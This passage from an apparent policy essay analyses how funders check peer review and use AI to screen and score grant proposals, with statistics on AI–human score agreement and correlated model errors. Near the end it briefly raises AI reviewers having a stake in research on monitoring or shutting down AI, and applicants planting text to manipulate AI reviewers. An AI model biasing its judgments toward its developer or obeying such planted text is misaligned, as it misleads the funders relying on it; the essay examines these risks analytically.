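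FASEB, the federation of biological societies, told NIH that new indicators should supplement expert review, not replace it, and warned against rewarding what is easiest to count (Neely, 2026, *FASEB Responds to NIH RFI on Measuring and Rewarding Scientific Impact*). Both points are reasonable, but they leave a funder relying on more experts to check its experts. Faherty (2026), in *New Science's Report on the NSF*, argues that nobody can properly judge most proposed NSF reforms without a widely accepted, rigorous measure of scientific output.

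A funder can check its reviewers' scores by asking independent specialists, who haven't been told those scores, to compare pairs of finished projects and judge which contributed more. It can also pay for replications of a random sample of findings, or count how many other laboratories use a project's data. Each of these measures has flaws, but a funder would have more reason to trust a panel whose scores predicted all of them than one whose scores predicted only citations.

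### A checking routine

The first step, which costs almost nothing, is for the funder to keep every reviewer's critiques and scores from before and after discussion, for rejected proposals as well as successful ones. Marcum wants NIH to publish the scores of all applications, including those it turned down, so that outsiders can see whether agencies favour a narrow range of theories. Some rejected applicants would object to that. Giving approved researchers access under confidentiality rules would provide most of the benefit. This has already worked for Fang and colleagues, who could challenge Li and Agha's interpretation because Li and an NIH official gave them the data.

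Next, the funder sends a random sample of proposals, including weak ones, to a second panel that doesn't know the first panel's verdicts. If the true correlation between the panels' average scores is 0.5, a sample of 100 proposals will usually give an estimate within 0.15 of it, and a sample of 400 within about 0.07. With three reviewers per proposal, the sample of 100 takes 300 extra reviews. The results arrive within months, but they show only how consistently panels score proposals, not whether the scores are right.

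To test validity, the funder has to support some projects regardless of their exact scores. Lindner and Nakamura say a proper test would require funding projects at random from the whole range of applications and carrying them out unchanged. Few agencies could defend spending millions on proposals that every reviewer thought hopeless. A workable compromise is to reserve about 2% of awards for a random draw from a wide band around the payline, say from the 5th percentile to the 40th, with half the awards going to each end of the band. A narrower band would be cheaper, but the funder would learn little about its reviewers from it, since nobody expects projects at the 10th and 12th percentiles to differ.

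The number of projects needed depends on the measure. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, when results have a standard deviation of s, each group needs about:

n = 15.7 × (s ÷ d)²

| Measure | Difference to detect | Projects in each group |
|---|---|---|
| Citation count | 15% of the average | 2,700 |
| Share of projects with a rare major success | 5% against 7% | 2,200 |
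| Citation rank within field and year, from 0 to 100 | 5 points | 520 |
| Share of findings that replicate | 50% against 60% | 390 |
| Citation rank within field and year, from 0 to 100 | 10 points | 130 |

Raw citation counts need such large samples because a few grants receive an enormous number of citations. Using ranks reduces the effect of those outliers, but it also obscures how much a rare breakthrough is worth. NIH made about 3,400 new R01 awards a year in 2007 and 2008. At that rate, reserving 2% of awards would supply the 260 projects for the last row in about four years, and the results would take perhaps another five. A foundation that makes 40 awards a year would have to pool its data with other funders.

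A funder can evaluate its review procedure this way, but not individual reviewers. Even with 30 completed projects per reviewer, the correlation between one reviewer's scores and the projects' results would be uncertain by about 0.35 in either direction, so a good reviewer could look useless.

It should also follow rejected projects by asking applicants after five years what became of the idea and who paid for it, and report how many it could not trace. Before looking at any results, it should publish its measures, the years it will include and the smallest difference that would matter. In Wang's study, for example, favouring papers on which reviewers disagreed beat a random draw in the data up to 2023, but not after Wang added data from 2024. An analyst free to choose the final year could have reported either result.

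NSF may soon try something like this. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced experiments with golden tickets and distributed review, and NSF promises in *Office of Metascience (OD/OMS)* to publish the new office's experiments and findings. To test tickets fairly, NSF could give half of the extra awards to proposals with a ticket and half to those with the next-best average scores, then compare the two groups on measures it chose in advance.

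Some researchers doubt that the office will be neutral. In *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan* (Zhang, 2026), Mary Feeney, a former NSF program director, says it needs to be independent and trusted, not a cover for a political agenda. An agency that wanted to give its own officials more power over grants could run a small study, find no significant link between scores and results, and announce that panels add nothing. An agency could guard against this by letting outside statisticians set the sample size and hold the data, and by testing its officials' own choices the same way.

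## Using AI to screen and score proposals

Funders need more reviewing than experts are willing to do. *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations* (Thorne, James and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers turn down nine in ten of UKRI's requests to review, while competitive applications have nearly doubled since 2017 and the share that win has fallen from 36% to 19%. These figures imply that UKRI now needs nearly twice as many proposals reviewed to make about the same number of awards. Decisions in its major schemes now often take more than 18 months. Some funders are therefore trying out large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to filter or score proposals.

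Applicants already use the same technology to write. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, counted how often 68 words and phrases that language models tend to overuse appeared in 221,425 abstracts of grants funded by NSF, NIH and UKRI. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, these terms became 52% more common at NSF, 27% more common at NIH and 54% more common at UKRI. Neither the abstracts nor their sentences got longer, so the change was in word choice.

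Naser estimated how many abstracts had substantial help from AI by setting a threshold rate for these words that few abstracts exceeded before ChatGPT, then counting how many more exceeded it afterwards. The excess was 4% to 8% of abstracts at NSF, 1% to 4% at NIH and 3% to 7% at UKRI, depending on the threshold. These are minimum figures, since anyone can delete the telltale words. The words have become less common at NSF and UKRI since their peak in 2024 and 2025, perhaps because newer models use them less. Naser studied only successful proposals, so the data can't show how much AI contributed to the growth in applications, which tighter budgets also help to explain.

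### La Caixa, CRANE and UKRI

The "la Caixa" Foundation, a Spanish philanthropy, uses AI to flag biomedical proposals that may be too weak for a full review. According to Sandström and Thelwall, two experts then read each flagged proposal quickly, and the foundation rejects it at this stage only if both also judge it weak. All other proposals get three detailed reviews. The procedure has slightly reduced the number of reviews the foundation needs.

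CRANE, a British cybersecurity network, gave AI much more power. It is funded by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), part of UKRI, and in June 2026 it offered about £580,000 for pilot projects. In its call for proposals, CRANE (2026) told applicants that it might use AI in "initial assessment", but that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and a panel would make the final ranking. AI then rejected half of the applications before anyone had read them, Times Higher Education reported on 25 September in *AI-only research grant rejection in UKRI-funded call sparks alarm* (2026). Academics objected, and by 5 October CRANE had agreed to review all the applications again, according to Times Higher Education's *Grant proposals rejected by ‘AI triage’ to be reassessed* (2026).

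The call had included research on avoiding automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, and on maintaining "meaningful human control". A human check would have been quick. CRANE limited the main text of a proposal to 4,000 words, which takes about 16 minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so one person could have read the main text of 100 rejected proposals in under 27 hours.

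UKRI had announced its own plans two weeks before the news about CRANE came out. AI-assisted assessment is one of UKRI's eight measures, which it began introducing in October 2026. The others are:

- limiting applications to some popular calls
- making larger and longer awards for government priorities
- letting programme directors choose how to assess each call
- interviewing applicants for higher-risk awards
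- using distributed peer review more widely
- testing triage by UKRI's own staff, who could reject proposals without outside review
- trying out weighted scores that balance excellence against a call's strategic aims

Several of these measures would reduce the need for outside reviewers without any AI, though they have drawbacks. Salmon points out that limits on applications shift selection to universities, which may be less experienced at it, and that larger awards make the outcome of each application matter more.

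UKRI is starting by testing AI on past applications. It and the UK Metascience Unit will compare the AI's assessments with the decisions UKRI made at the time.

| Funder | What the AI does | What happens to a good proposal that the AI underrates |
|---|---|---|
| La Caixa | Flags weak proposals | Two experts read it, and either can save it |
| CRANE, September 2026 | Rejects half of all proposals | Nobody reads it |
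| UKRI's trial | Assesses past proposals | Nothing, because UKRI has already decided |

### What reviewers may do with AI

These funders chose to use AI themselves, but reviewers who want its help face stricter rules. The European Research Council's guidelines, *The use of AI in grant proposal evaluation* (2026), forbid reviewers to delegate any part of the evaluation to AI or to disclose a proposal to an outside system. A reviewer therefore can't upload a proposal to ChatGPT, or even ask a model on their own computer to summarise it, though nobody else would see the text. Reviewers may use AI to search for information on the topic, translate a review or polish its language, provided they don't reveal the proposal or let the AI add arguments. The ERC would rather receive a reviewer's rough bullet points than have AI expand them into paragraphs.

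In the US, NIH banned its reviewers in June 2023 from using generative AI to analyse applications or write critiques, and that December NSF told its reviewers not to upload proposals to AI tools it had not approved. Thorne and colleagues describe a double standard in Britain, where applicants may use AI to brainstorm, structure and edit their proposals but reviewers may not use it at all. They argue that this will lead to either worse reviews or longer waits.

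Like the rules on undeclared conflicts of interest, such bans are hard to enforce because the funder sees only the finished review. Sandström and Thelwall cite a report that peer reviewers commonly use AI, often against guidance. A funder that bans AI may therefore still receive AI-written reviews without knowing which they are or which model wrote them. If it runs a model itself, it at least knows both and can keep the proposals on its own computers.

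### How closely AI scores follow people's

The fullest evidence on ordinary research grants comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, which Mike Thelwall and colleagues released in September 2026. UKRI gave the team 2,267 applications to four open calls from 2023, two run by ESRC and two by EPSRC. Reviewers had scored each application from 1 to 6. Funding panel members had then read the reviewers' scores and comments and scored the shortlisted applications from 0 to 10.

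The team tested six models that anyone can download, on a system that UKRI had cut off from the internet. The prompts used the funders' published criteria. The best model was Google's mid-sized Gemma 3 27B, which scored each proposal ten times, with the prompt worded slightly differently each time. Averaging these scores gives a finer result than a single score. For example, a proposal that gets 4 eight times and 5 twice averages 4.2, which suggests that it is slightly better than one that gets only 4s.

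Gemma's scores had an average correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. This is slightly higher than the correlation of 0.24 between two reviewers, but the comparison flatters the model, because an average is easier to match than one person's score. If r is the correlation between two people, the expected correlation between one person and the average of n others is:

r√n ÷ √(1 + (n − 1)r)

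With three others and an r of 0.24, this comes to 0.34. The table compares like with like.

| Compared with | Gemma 3 27B | Another person of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 0.19 | 0.24 |
| The reviewers' average | 0.26 | About 0.34, by the formula |
| One panellist | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| The panellists' average | 0.17 | About 0.50, by the formula |

The model did somewhat worse than a reviewer and much worse than a panellist. In one of the ESRC calls, its correlation with single panellists was only 0.08. But the comparison with panellists is biased against the model. The panellists had all seen the same reviews, which would make them agree more with each other, while the model had seen none. They also scored only shortlisted proposals, and a narrow range of quality lowers correlations.

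Thelwall's team also calculated how often the model would pick whichever of two proposals had the higher average score from reviewers. It would do so 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The model's scores also varied less than the reviewers'. In the first EPSRC call, the reviewers' scores had a mean of 4.37 and a standard deviation of 0.82, while Gemma's had a mean of 4.70 and a standard deviation of 0.29. If both sets of scores followed bell curves, a cut-off of 4 would reject about a third of the proposals using the reviewers' scores but fewer than 1% using Gemma's. A funder can use such scores to rank proposals, but can't use the same cut-off as for human scores.

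Thelwall and colleagues suggest that AI could replace one of the reviewers at the first stage. By the formulas for averages, the average of two reviewers' scores has an expected correlation of 0.62 with the opinion of the whole pool of reviewers. Adding a third reviewer raises this to 0.70. Adding the model instead raises it to about 0.66, roughly half the gain, if the model's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers'. The funder would first have to stretch the model's scores to the same spread as the reviewers', or they would have little effect on the average.

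These results don't measure what the best models of late 2026 can do. The tested models were of modest size and were given only the sections of each proposal on its vision and approach, while human reviewers also had those on the team, the budget and ethics. A model given the full text might agree with the reviewers more. Sandström and Thelwall cite earlier research in which mid-sized models did nearly as well as larger ones such as ChatGPT at evaluating academic work. This is a reason to doubt that size alone would make a great difference, but it doesn't show how well models released since then would do.

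### Evidence from other competitions

Sandström and Thelwall had earlier run a similar test on the Swedish medical fellowships in which Wennerås and Wold found nepotism and sexism. They scanned 142 applications from 1994, had AI translate the Swedish ones, checked the translations and had six models score the applications. The correlation between the AI scores and the experts' average scores was 0.22 across the models. The best result was 0.33, about half the correlation of 0.62 between expert panels in the 26 cases where two panels had scored the same proposal. The sample was small and the competition was three decades old, but the figures are close to those from the much larger UK study.

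The best result came from giving Gemma only the titles and summaries. With the full proposals, its correlation fell to 0.24. The difference could be due to chance, but the models generally did about as well without the main text as with it. A model can't assess methods it wasn't given, so Sandström and Thelwall call the scores pattern-based guesses, not evaluations "in any meaningful sense". The scores may reflect topics or kinds of project that experts in a field tend to like.

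Thelwall's team cites a study of proposals to a physics facility in which correlations between AI and expert scores ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, depending on the year and the tool. These were applications to use specialised equipment, which may be easier to compare than research grant proposals. Nagarajappa and colleagues (2026) studied automated screening of proposals to a national funding programme in India but, as Thelwall's team notes, didn't name their model or explain their methods in detail, so it is hard for other funders to learn much from the results.

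### What a cut by AI would lose

Suppose a funder has 100 proposals and an AI whose scores have a correlation of 0.26 with reviewers' scores. If the funder rejects the half that the AI scores lowest and sends the rest to reviewers, how many of the 20 proposals the reviewers would have liked best does it lose?

If scores follow a bell curve, the reviewers' scores for those 20 proposals average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. The AI's scores for them average only 0.26 × 1.4, or 0.36, standard deviations above the mean, and vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.26²), or 0.97. The chance that one of the 20 lands in the AI's bottom half is about Φ(−0.36 ÷ 0.97), or 35%. The funder would therefore lose about seven of the 20 best proposals before anyone read them, compared with ten if it rejected half of all proposals at random.

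The losses are much smaller if the AI rejects fewer proposals. The last column shows what would happen if the funder instead relied on one human reviewer, whose scores have a correlation of 0.34 with the average score of three other reviewers.

| Share of proposals rejected | Best fifth lost by coin toss | Best fifth lost by AI | Best fifth lost by one reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
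| 20% | 20% | 11% | 8% |
| 50% | 50% | 35% | 31% |

One person who could reject half of the proposals would reject almost as many good ones as the AI. CRANE's AI may have been better or worse than Gemma, but rejecting half of all proposals on a single opinion would have been risky whether it came from a person or an AI.

A procedure like la Caixa's does far better. Suppose that the AI flags half of the 100 proposals, that two experts quickly read each flagged one, and that each expert would reject half of all proposals. If the experts are as good as ordinary reviewers and judge independently, both will reject about 17 of the flagged proposals, and the funder will lose about one of the best 20. If the AI rejected 17 on its own, the funder would lose about two.

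The experts have to read 50 proposals to remove 17, which limits the savings. The funder avoids about 52 of 300 detailed reviews but needs 100 quick ones. If a quick review takes a quarter as long as a detailed one, the funder saves the equivalent of 27 detailed reviews, or 9%. If it takes more than about half as long, the funder saves nothing. So it is not surprising that la Caixa has saved only a little.

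The benefit also depends on the experts not deferring to the AI. *SAGE* (Varapaev, Chetvergov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides a funder's criteria into 228 small checks and drafts a review for people to correct. It was tested on 35 applications from nonprofit organisations, none of which were research proposals. The system's scores had a correlation of 0.41 with scores that reviewers had given before it existed, and 0.61 with scores from a second round, in which reviewers read its drafts first. The higher correlation in the second round gives some reason to worry about deference, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is for whole applications and the second for single criteria.

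In the second round, SAGE also agreed with reviewers much better than a simpler AI system did. It scored 0.58 and the simpler system 0.33 on nearly the same assessments, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Varapaev and colleagues take this as support for SAGE's design. But the reviewers had read SAGE's drafts and not the other system's, so SAGE's influence on them may explain some of the gap. A funder that wants independent second opinions should collect the experts' verdicts before showing them the AI's.

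### Agreement with people who disagree

All these tests use reviewers' scores as the right answers, although reviewers often disagree. Even an AI that exactly predicted the whole reviewer pool's average score for each proposal would correlate imperfectly with the average of three reviewers. Because that three-reviewer average has a reliability of 0.49, the correlation would be √0.49, or 0.70. Gemma's 0.26 should therefore be compared with 0.70 rather than 1, and it is still well below that.

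Suppose three reviewers each give a proposal a 5, and none of them knows that the archive it depends on has closed. An AI that spots the problem and gives a 2 will lower its correlation with the reviewers. An AI could raise its correlation by learning which topics reviewers find fashionable, without understanding any of the science, or by marking down novel proposals if reviewers do. Agreement with reviewers is useful for ruling out an AI whose scores are random, but it doesn't show whether the AI or the reviewers are right when they differ.

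Thelwall's team admits that nobody knows how good reviewers are at picking the best proposals, but still thinks experts' opinions should come first. One reason is that experts can respond to a new problem, such as a new virus, or notice that a field needs to keep its promising young researchers. The team fears that replacing human reviewers entirely with AI could harm a field in the long run, but acknowledges that human reviewers can also lead a field into weak or irrelevant work.

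UKRI's retrospective trial will face this problem, because it compares AI verdicts with past decisions. Where the two differ, there will often be no project results to show which was right, but UKRI could send a sample of the disputed proposals to new reviewers who don't know either verdict. If they agreed with the AI about as often as with the original decision, that would suggest the AI was adding useful information, at least on those proposals. UKRI should also use applications more recent than the AI's training data, because details of funded projects are public and the training data might otherwise include them.

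### Flaws with known answers

Another way to test an AI without relying on reviewers' opinions is to add flaws to a proposal and see whether the AI detects them. Thorne and colleagues obtained six EPSRC proposals from a computer science department and prepared 42 kinds of flaw. They inflated budgets, removed key staff, made schedules unrealistically short, made the methods vague and deleted explanations of acronyms. They also altered some of the funder's calls so that the proposals no longer fitted them.

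They then used GPT-OSS-20B, a model that OpenAI had released for download, to review each damaged proposal in one of three ways. It read the whole proposal at once, reviewed it section by section, or played a council of five characters, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, and combined their opinions. Three other AI models judged whether each review had criticised the planted flaw, and two of them agreed perfectly with a person on a sample of 50.

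Overall, the reviews caught 21% of the flaws. Reading section by section caught about 29%, compared with 17% for each of the other methods. The council used far more computing power than the single reading but did no better. The reviews caught 41% of the mismatches with the call but only 6% of the flaws in clarity, and they never noticed when an acronym wasn't explained. Thorne and colleagues think this is because language models learn to fill gaps by guessing from the context. That helps in conversation, but a reviewer ought to point out what the applicant hasn't explained.

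The missed flaws matter because experienced EPSRC reviewers had complained about unexplained acronyms and missing background in the original proposals. The model's comments were mostly valid but focused on compliance with rules, such as those on data protection, which the reviewers considered too minor for a funding panel. The study used one family of models and six proposals from one university, so its percentages may not apply to other models or proposals. It also doesn't report how many of the planted flaws people would have caught, so a funder can't tell whether 21% is much worse than a busy reviewer would manage.

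The model also gave the same proposal different scores on repeated readings. When it read each proposal all at once, only 14% of the variation in its scores came from differences between proposals, compared with 50% when it worked section by section. The Spearman–Brown formula implies that averaging ten all-at-once readings would raise the 14% to about 62%. A funder can easily afford ten readings by a model but would struggle to find ten reviewers. However, averaging won't help if the model misses unexplained acronyms every time.

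### Who answers for the decision

UKRI designs the calls and chooses the reviewers, but it largely leaves the choice of proposals to the academics who review them and sit on its panels. Thelwall's team points out that using AI to support reviewers would shift part of the responsibility for the outcome from academics to the funder, and that replacing reviewers with AI would shift all of it.

A funder that uses AI to score proposals has to make technical choices that affect who wins. The UK study used a short prompt and a longer one with more of the funder's guidance. For the first ESRC call, Gemma's average score was 4.41 with the short prompt and 4.82 with the long one. If a funder rejected everything below 4.5, and scores followed a bell curve, it would turn away about 58% of the proposals with the short prompt and 14% with the long one. That difference would come from the prompt rather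 than from any academic's judgment. The choice of model matters too, because the political priorities of a commercial developer, or those in the training data, could affect scores on sensitive topics such as gender identity.

An official can't check the reasoning in an AI's critique of a chemistry proposal any better than in a human expert's. But the funder can test an AI in ways it can't test a person. It can give the same model thousands of old proposals, plant flaws in them, or change the applicant's university and see whether the score changes. The funder would have to repeat the tests whenever it changed models, though, and it couldn't wait years to see how the projects turned out, because by then it would probably be using a different model.

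Thelwall and colleagues think that AI might occasionally decide alone, for example on emergency funding, on grants too small to justify experts' time, or in place of a lottery. Sandström and Thelwall similarly suggest using it to break ties. But AI is a questionable substitute for a lottery. When proposals are nearly tied, its scores would probably be little better than chance at identifying the one reviewers would prefer. If it were slightly biased against some kind of project, it would reject that kind repeatedly, whereas a draw gives every tied applicant the same chance. The funder would also lose the fair comparison between winners and losers that a draw provides.

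CRANE's awards were fairly small, at £50,000 or less, but applicants still objected. The call had mentioned AI, but it also said that reviewers and panel members would assess applications, so applicants could reasonably expect a person to read theirs. Before applicants start writing, a funder should tell them whether AI may reject proposals, what share it may reject at most, and how to ask for a human reading. CRANE's call also made reviewers accountable for their reviews, but a proposal assessed only by AI had no reviewer, so CRANE itself was accountable for the rejection.

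## When AI reviewers judge AI research

Researchers have tested AI reviewers more on AI research than on any other subject, because AI conferences receive more papers than their reviewers can handle and their organisers know how to build such systems. AI reviewers are also most likely to have a conflict of interest in this field, since a language model may judge research by its own developer or a rival, or a method for controlling models like itself. Nearly all the evidence comes from finished papers, and an AI reviewer that does well on those may do worse on proposals, which have no results to inspect.

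### Two committees at NeurIPS

NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, has twice measured how far its human reviewers agree. In 2014 its organisers sent about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. The committees disagreed about 43 of the 166 papers they both reviewed, and each accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted. In 2021, when the conference had more than five times as many submissions, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment with 882 papers and got almost the same result (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023).

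In 2021 the committees disagreed about 23% of the papers. They would have disagreed about 35% if each had accepted the same share at random. For 24 papers, each committee was unanimous but the two reached opposite decisions. They agreed least about which papers were best. One committee chose 29 papers to highlight at the conference and the other chose 25, with three in common. Discussion and authors' replies made little difference to how closely the committees agreed. The correlation between their average scores was 0.575 beforehand and 0.586 afterwards.

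Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, followed up the 2014 papers. Reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations among 414 accepted papers, but better scores did go with more citations among rejected papers that later appeared elsewhere. The reviewers seem to have been good at recognising weak papers and poor at ranking strong ones, although the narrow range of quality among accepted papers would also lower the correlation. An AI that copied these reviewers perfectly would have the same trouble choosing among the best papers.

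### What a panel of models is worth

Averaging many runs of one model doesn't remove the mistakes the model makes every time. Adding other models helps only to the extent that they make different mistakes.

Suppose that n reviewers score a proposal, that each one's error has variance σ², and that any two reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average contains n separate errors and n(n − 1) overlaps between them, so the variance of its error is:

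σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

With independent reviewers, the variance would be σ² divided by their number. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent reviewers that the panel is worth:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten AI reviewers whose errors correlate at 0.6 are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6, independent reviewers. Three people whose errors correlate at 0.1 are equivalent to 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.1), or 2.5. A thousand such AI reviewers would barely improve on ten, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, where ρ is the correlation between errors, and here that limit is about 1.7. The r in the Spearman–Brown formula is instead the correlation between whole scores. Recognising the same merits raises r but not ρ, which rises only when reviewers make the same mistakes.

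The effective number measures how far the models' errors cancel, but not how large each model's errors are. If each model's error variance were half a person's, the average of the ten models would be as accurate as the average of about 3.1 independent people, and so more accurate than the panel of three. A funder therefore has to measure both the accuracy of its AI reviewers and the overlap in their errors.

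The best measurements of how much AI models' errors overlap come from tasks with known answers. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The models' majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely better than the best single model (71.8%). Kohli estimated that a majority vote of nine independent models with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, but the models also shared mistakes in a second task with more definite answers.

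*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found the same problem with multiple-choice questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time, on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best model alone scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the majority often outvoted it.

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. A rough estimate of the error correlation, ρ, is also possible for the 2014 NeurIPS reviewers. Cortes and Lawrence calculated that, after adjusting for strictness, half of the variation in scores was common to reviewers of the same paper. If this shared variation reflected only the papers' merits, the average scores of two separate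 groups of three reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.75. The actual correlation between the committees was 0.55. The shortfall suggests that members of the same committee shared some errors, perhaps by discussing the papers, and it implies a ρ of about 0.2.

| Task | Panel | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (Kohli) | 9 models | 0.39 | 2.2 |
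| Forecasting (*The Oracle's Fingerprint*) | 3 models | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Forecasting | 3 people | 0.1 to 0.3 | 1.9 to 2.5 |
| Reviewing for NeurIPS in 2014 (inferred) | 3 people | about 0.2 | 2.1 |

The last row leaves out mistakes the whole field makes, because both committees would have made them. The true figure for people is therefore probably higher than 0.2.

Buying models from different companies may do little to help a funder avoid shared errors. Kohli found an average error correlation of 0.39 between models from different families and about 0.44 between models from the same family, and the three most similar pairs all came from different families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reported a larger difference between developers, but also found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, so using better models may reduce mistakes without making them more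 varied.

### Evidence from actual reviews

None of those tasks is much like reviewing a proposal. The closest comparison comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), another large AI conference, which publishes its reviews. For *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues had AI reviewers based on GPT and Claude models assess 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The AI scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores.

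The models' scores have a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with the human reviewers' scores. Recognising what reviewers value would therefore explain less than 0.1 of the 0.49, even allowing for a lot of noise in the human scores. The rest must come from something the models share with each other and not with the reviewers, which could be common mistakes or real merits that people overlook. It isn't possible to tell which from the scores alone.

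In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared human reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals with reviews by three AI reviewers. They split the reviews into 2,960 separate criticisms and had 45 scientists rate them. They also paired each criticism in one review with each criticism in another. Both criticisms made the same point in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

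Part of that gap comes from the length of the reviews. The human reviews averaged 8.8 criticisms, while the AI reviews, which Kim's team capped at five, averaged 4.2. Longer reviews produce many more pairs of criticisms that don't match, even when the reviews make the same points. Multiplying each percentage by the number of criticisms in the other review roughly corrects for this. An AI criticism then has about 0.9 matches in another AI's review, and a human one has about 0.3 in another person's. By this measure, the AI reviewers repeated each other about three times as much as people did, rather than seven.

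An AI and a person made the same point in about 5% of pairs, close to the rate for two people. Adding one AI reviewer to two people should therefore bring nearly as much variety as adding a third person, but a second and third AI would add much less. AI reviewers reduce random disagreement but probably make shared errors worse.

Some human panels may already have this problem. Baumann and colleagues report that a detection tool classed 21% of the 75,800 reviews at ICLR 2026 as fully AI-generated. Papers received about four reviews each, so if the AI-written reviews were spread at random, about a fifth of papers would have had at least two. The organisers would have counted those as separate opinions, though they could have come from the same model.

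### Unfamiliar ideas

One reason to expect AI reviewers to be conservative is that a model trained on past reviews learns what earlier reviewers liked. If those reviewers marked down the most novel proposals, as evaluators seem to have done in the medical school experiment, the model could learn to do the same. This is an inference from how models learn, and the direct evidence is limited and mixed.

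In the largest trial, the general AI conference AAAI-26 gave one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers in its main review process. The system took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper. It gave no scores and replaced no human reviewers. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey with 5,834 responses, in which participants rated the AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, with the largest advantage in finding technical errors. People chose whether to answer, so the ratings may not represent everyone.

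The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact badly. Biswas and colleagues also planted 783 flaws in published papers. Their system caught 76% of the flaws in correctness but only 45% of those in significance. A stage devoted to significance had caught 53%, so the system lost some of these criticisms when it compiled the final review. Poor judgment of significance could hurt novel work or let trivial work through, so these results don't establish a bias in either direction.

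Scores give a slightly better clue. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) compared three models with human reviewers on 300 papers from ICLR 2026. The OpenAI and Claude models came closer to the human ratings for rejected papers and ordinary accepted ones, but gave comparatively low ratings to papers selected for talks. Baumann's team, however, found that GPT and Claude reviewers scored papers much higher than people did on average. Apparently, a model can give high scores overall and still seldom rate a paper as exceptional. But the papers selected for talks were those the conference thought best, not necessarily the most novel.

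Forecasts of results offer a more direct test, because someone eventually runs the experiment. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked models which of two ideas for achieving the same goal would do better on a set of standard tests. They collected the pairs from conference papers, and each of the 1,585 test pairs included at least one idea published after the main model's training data ended.

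Off-the-shelf models did no better than guessing. Wen and colleagues then trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 earlier pairs with known winners and gave it a tool for finding related papers, which raised its accuracy to 77%. On 45 pairs about language processing, the system was right 64.4% of the time, compared with 48.9% for the majority vote of five specialists.

That is 29 pairs right for the system and 22 for the specialists. With so few pairs, the system's true accuracy could be anywhere from about 50% to 78%, so the size of its lead is very uncertain. Picking the best specialist for each topic after seeing the answers would have given 27 right. The 77% on the full set is much firmer evidence that a model can learn to forecast results. The system also scored 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects, which it could not have seen in training.

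An untrained model given only the abstracts of related papers tended to favour older ideas and was right 38.8% of the time. Summaries of the full papers reduced this bias and raised its accuracy to 53.0%. The trained system was about as accurate when the newer idea won as when the older one did. At least in this task, a model's conservatism depended on its training and the information it received, and developers could reduce it.

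A funder could train a model on how projects turned out rather than on what reviewers wrote. That would avoid copying the reviewers' prejudices directly, but ideas that nobody tried have no results to train on. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) takes a similar approach, using pairs of ideas from public leaderboards that show which scored higher. These are still ideas that someone thought worth testing.

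Predicting which project will succeed is also different from choosing which to fund. In the earlier example, a perfect forecaster asked which project would probably do better would always pick the safe one, even though the long shot is worth twice as much on average. A funder that ranked proposals by such forecasts could therefore become more conservative as the forecasts improved, unless it also considered what success would be worth.

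### When the reviewer's developer has a stake

A language model can have something like a conflict of interest, even without a salary or former students. It may favour text that it or a related model wrote. Its developer may gain or lose from a proposal. The model may also review research on how to monitor, restrict or shut down AI systems, which affects its developer and every rival developer.

The first possibility has some indirect support. Baumann and colleagues found that AI reviewers scored papers 0.45 points higher, on average, after a model had rewritten them without changing the science. The reviewers may prefer AI-written text, or they may prefer tidy, conventional prose whoever wrote it, and the experiment doesn't separate the two. Either way, applicants who used AI would gain an advantage unrelated to their research. Applicants can also write text that manipulates an AI reviewer,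 so a funder needs security checks before relying on one.

Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, had AI systems as both lead authors and reviewers. *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) reports that three models scored 253 papers from 1 to 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores averaged 4.23, Claude Sonnet 4's 3.0 and GPT-5's 2.30. Papers needed an average of 4.0 across the three models to go on to a human expert. If Gemini had been the only reviewer, the average paper would have passed. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the favourable results.

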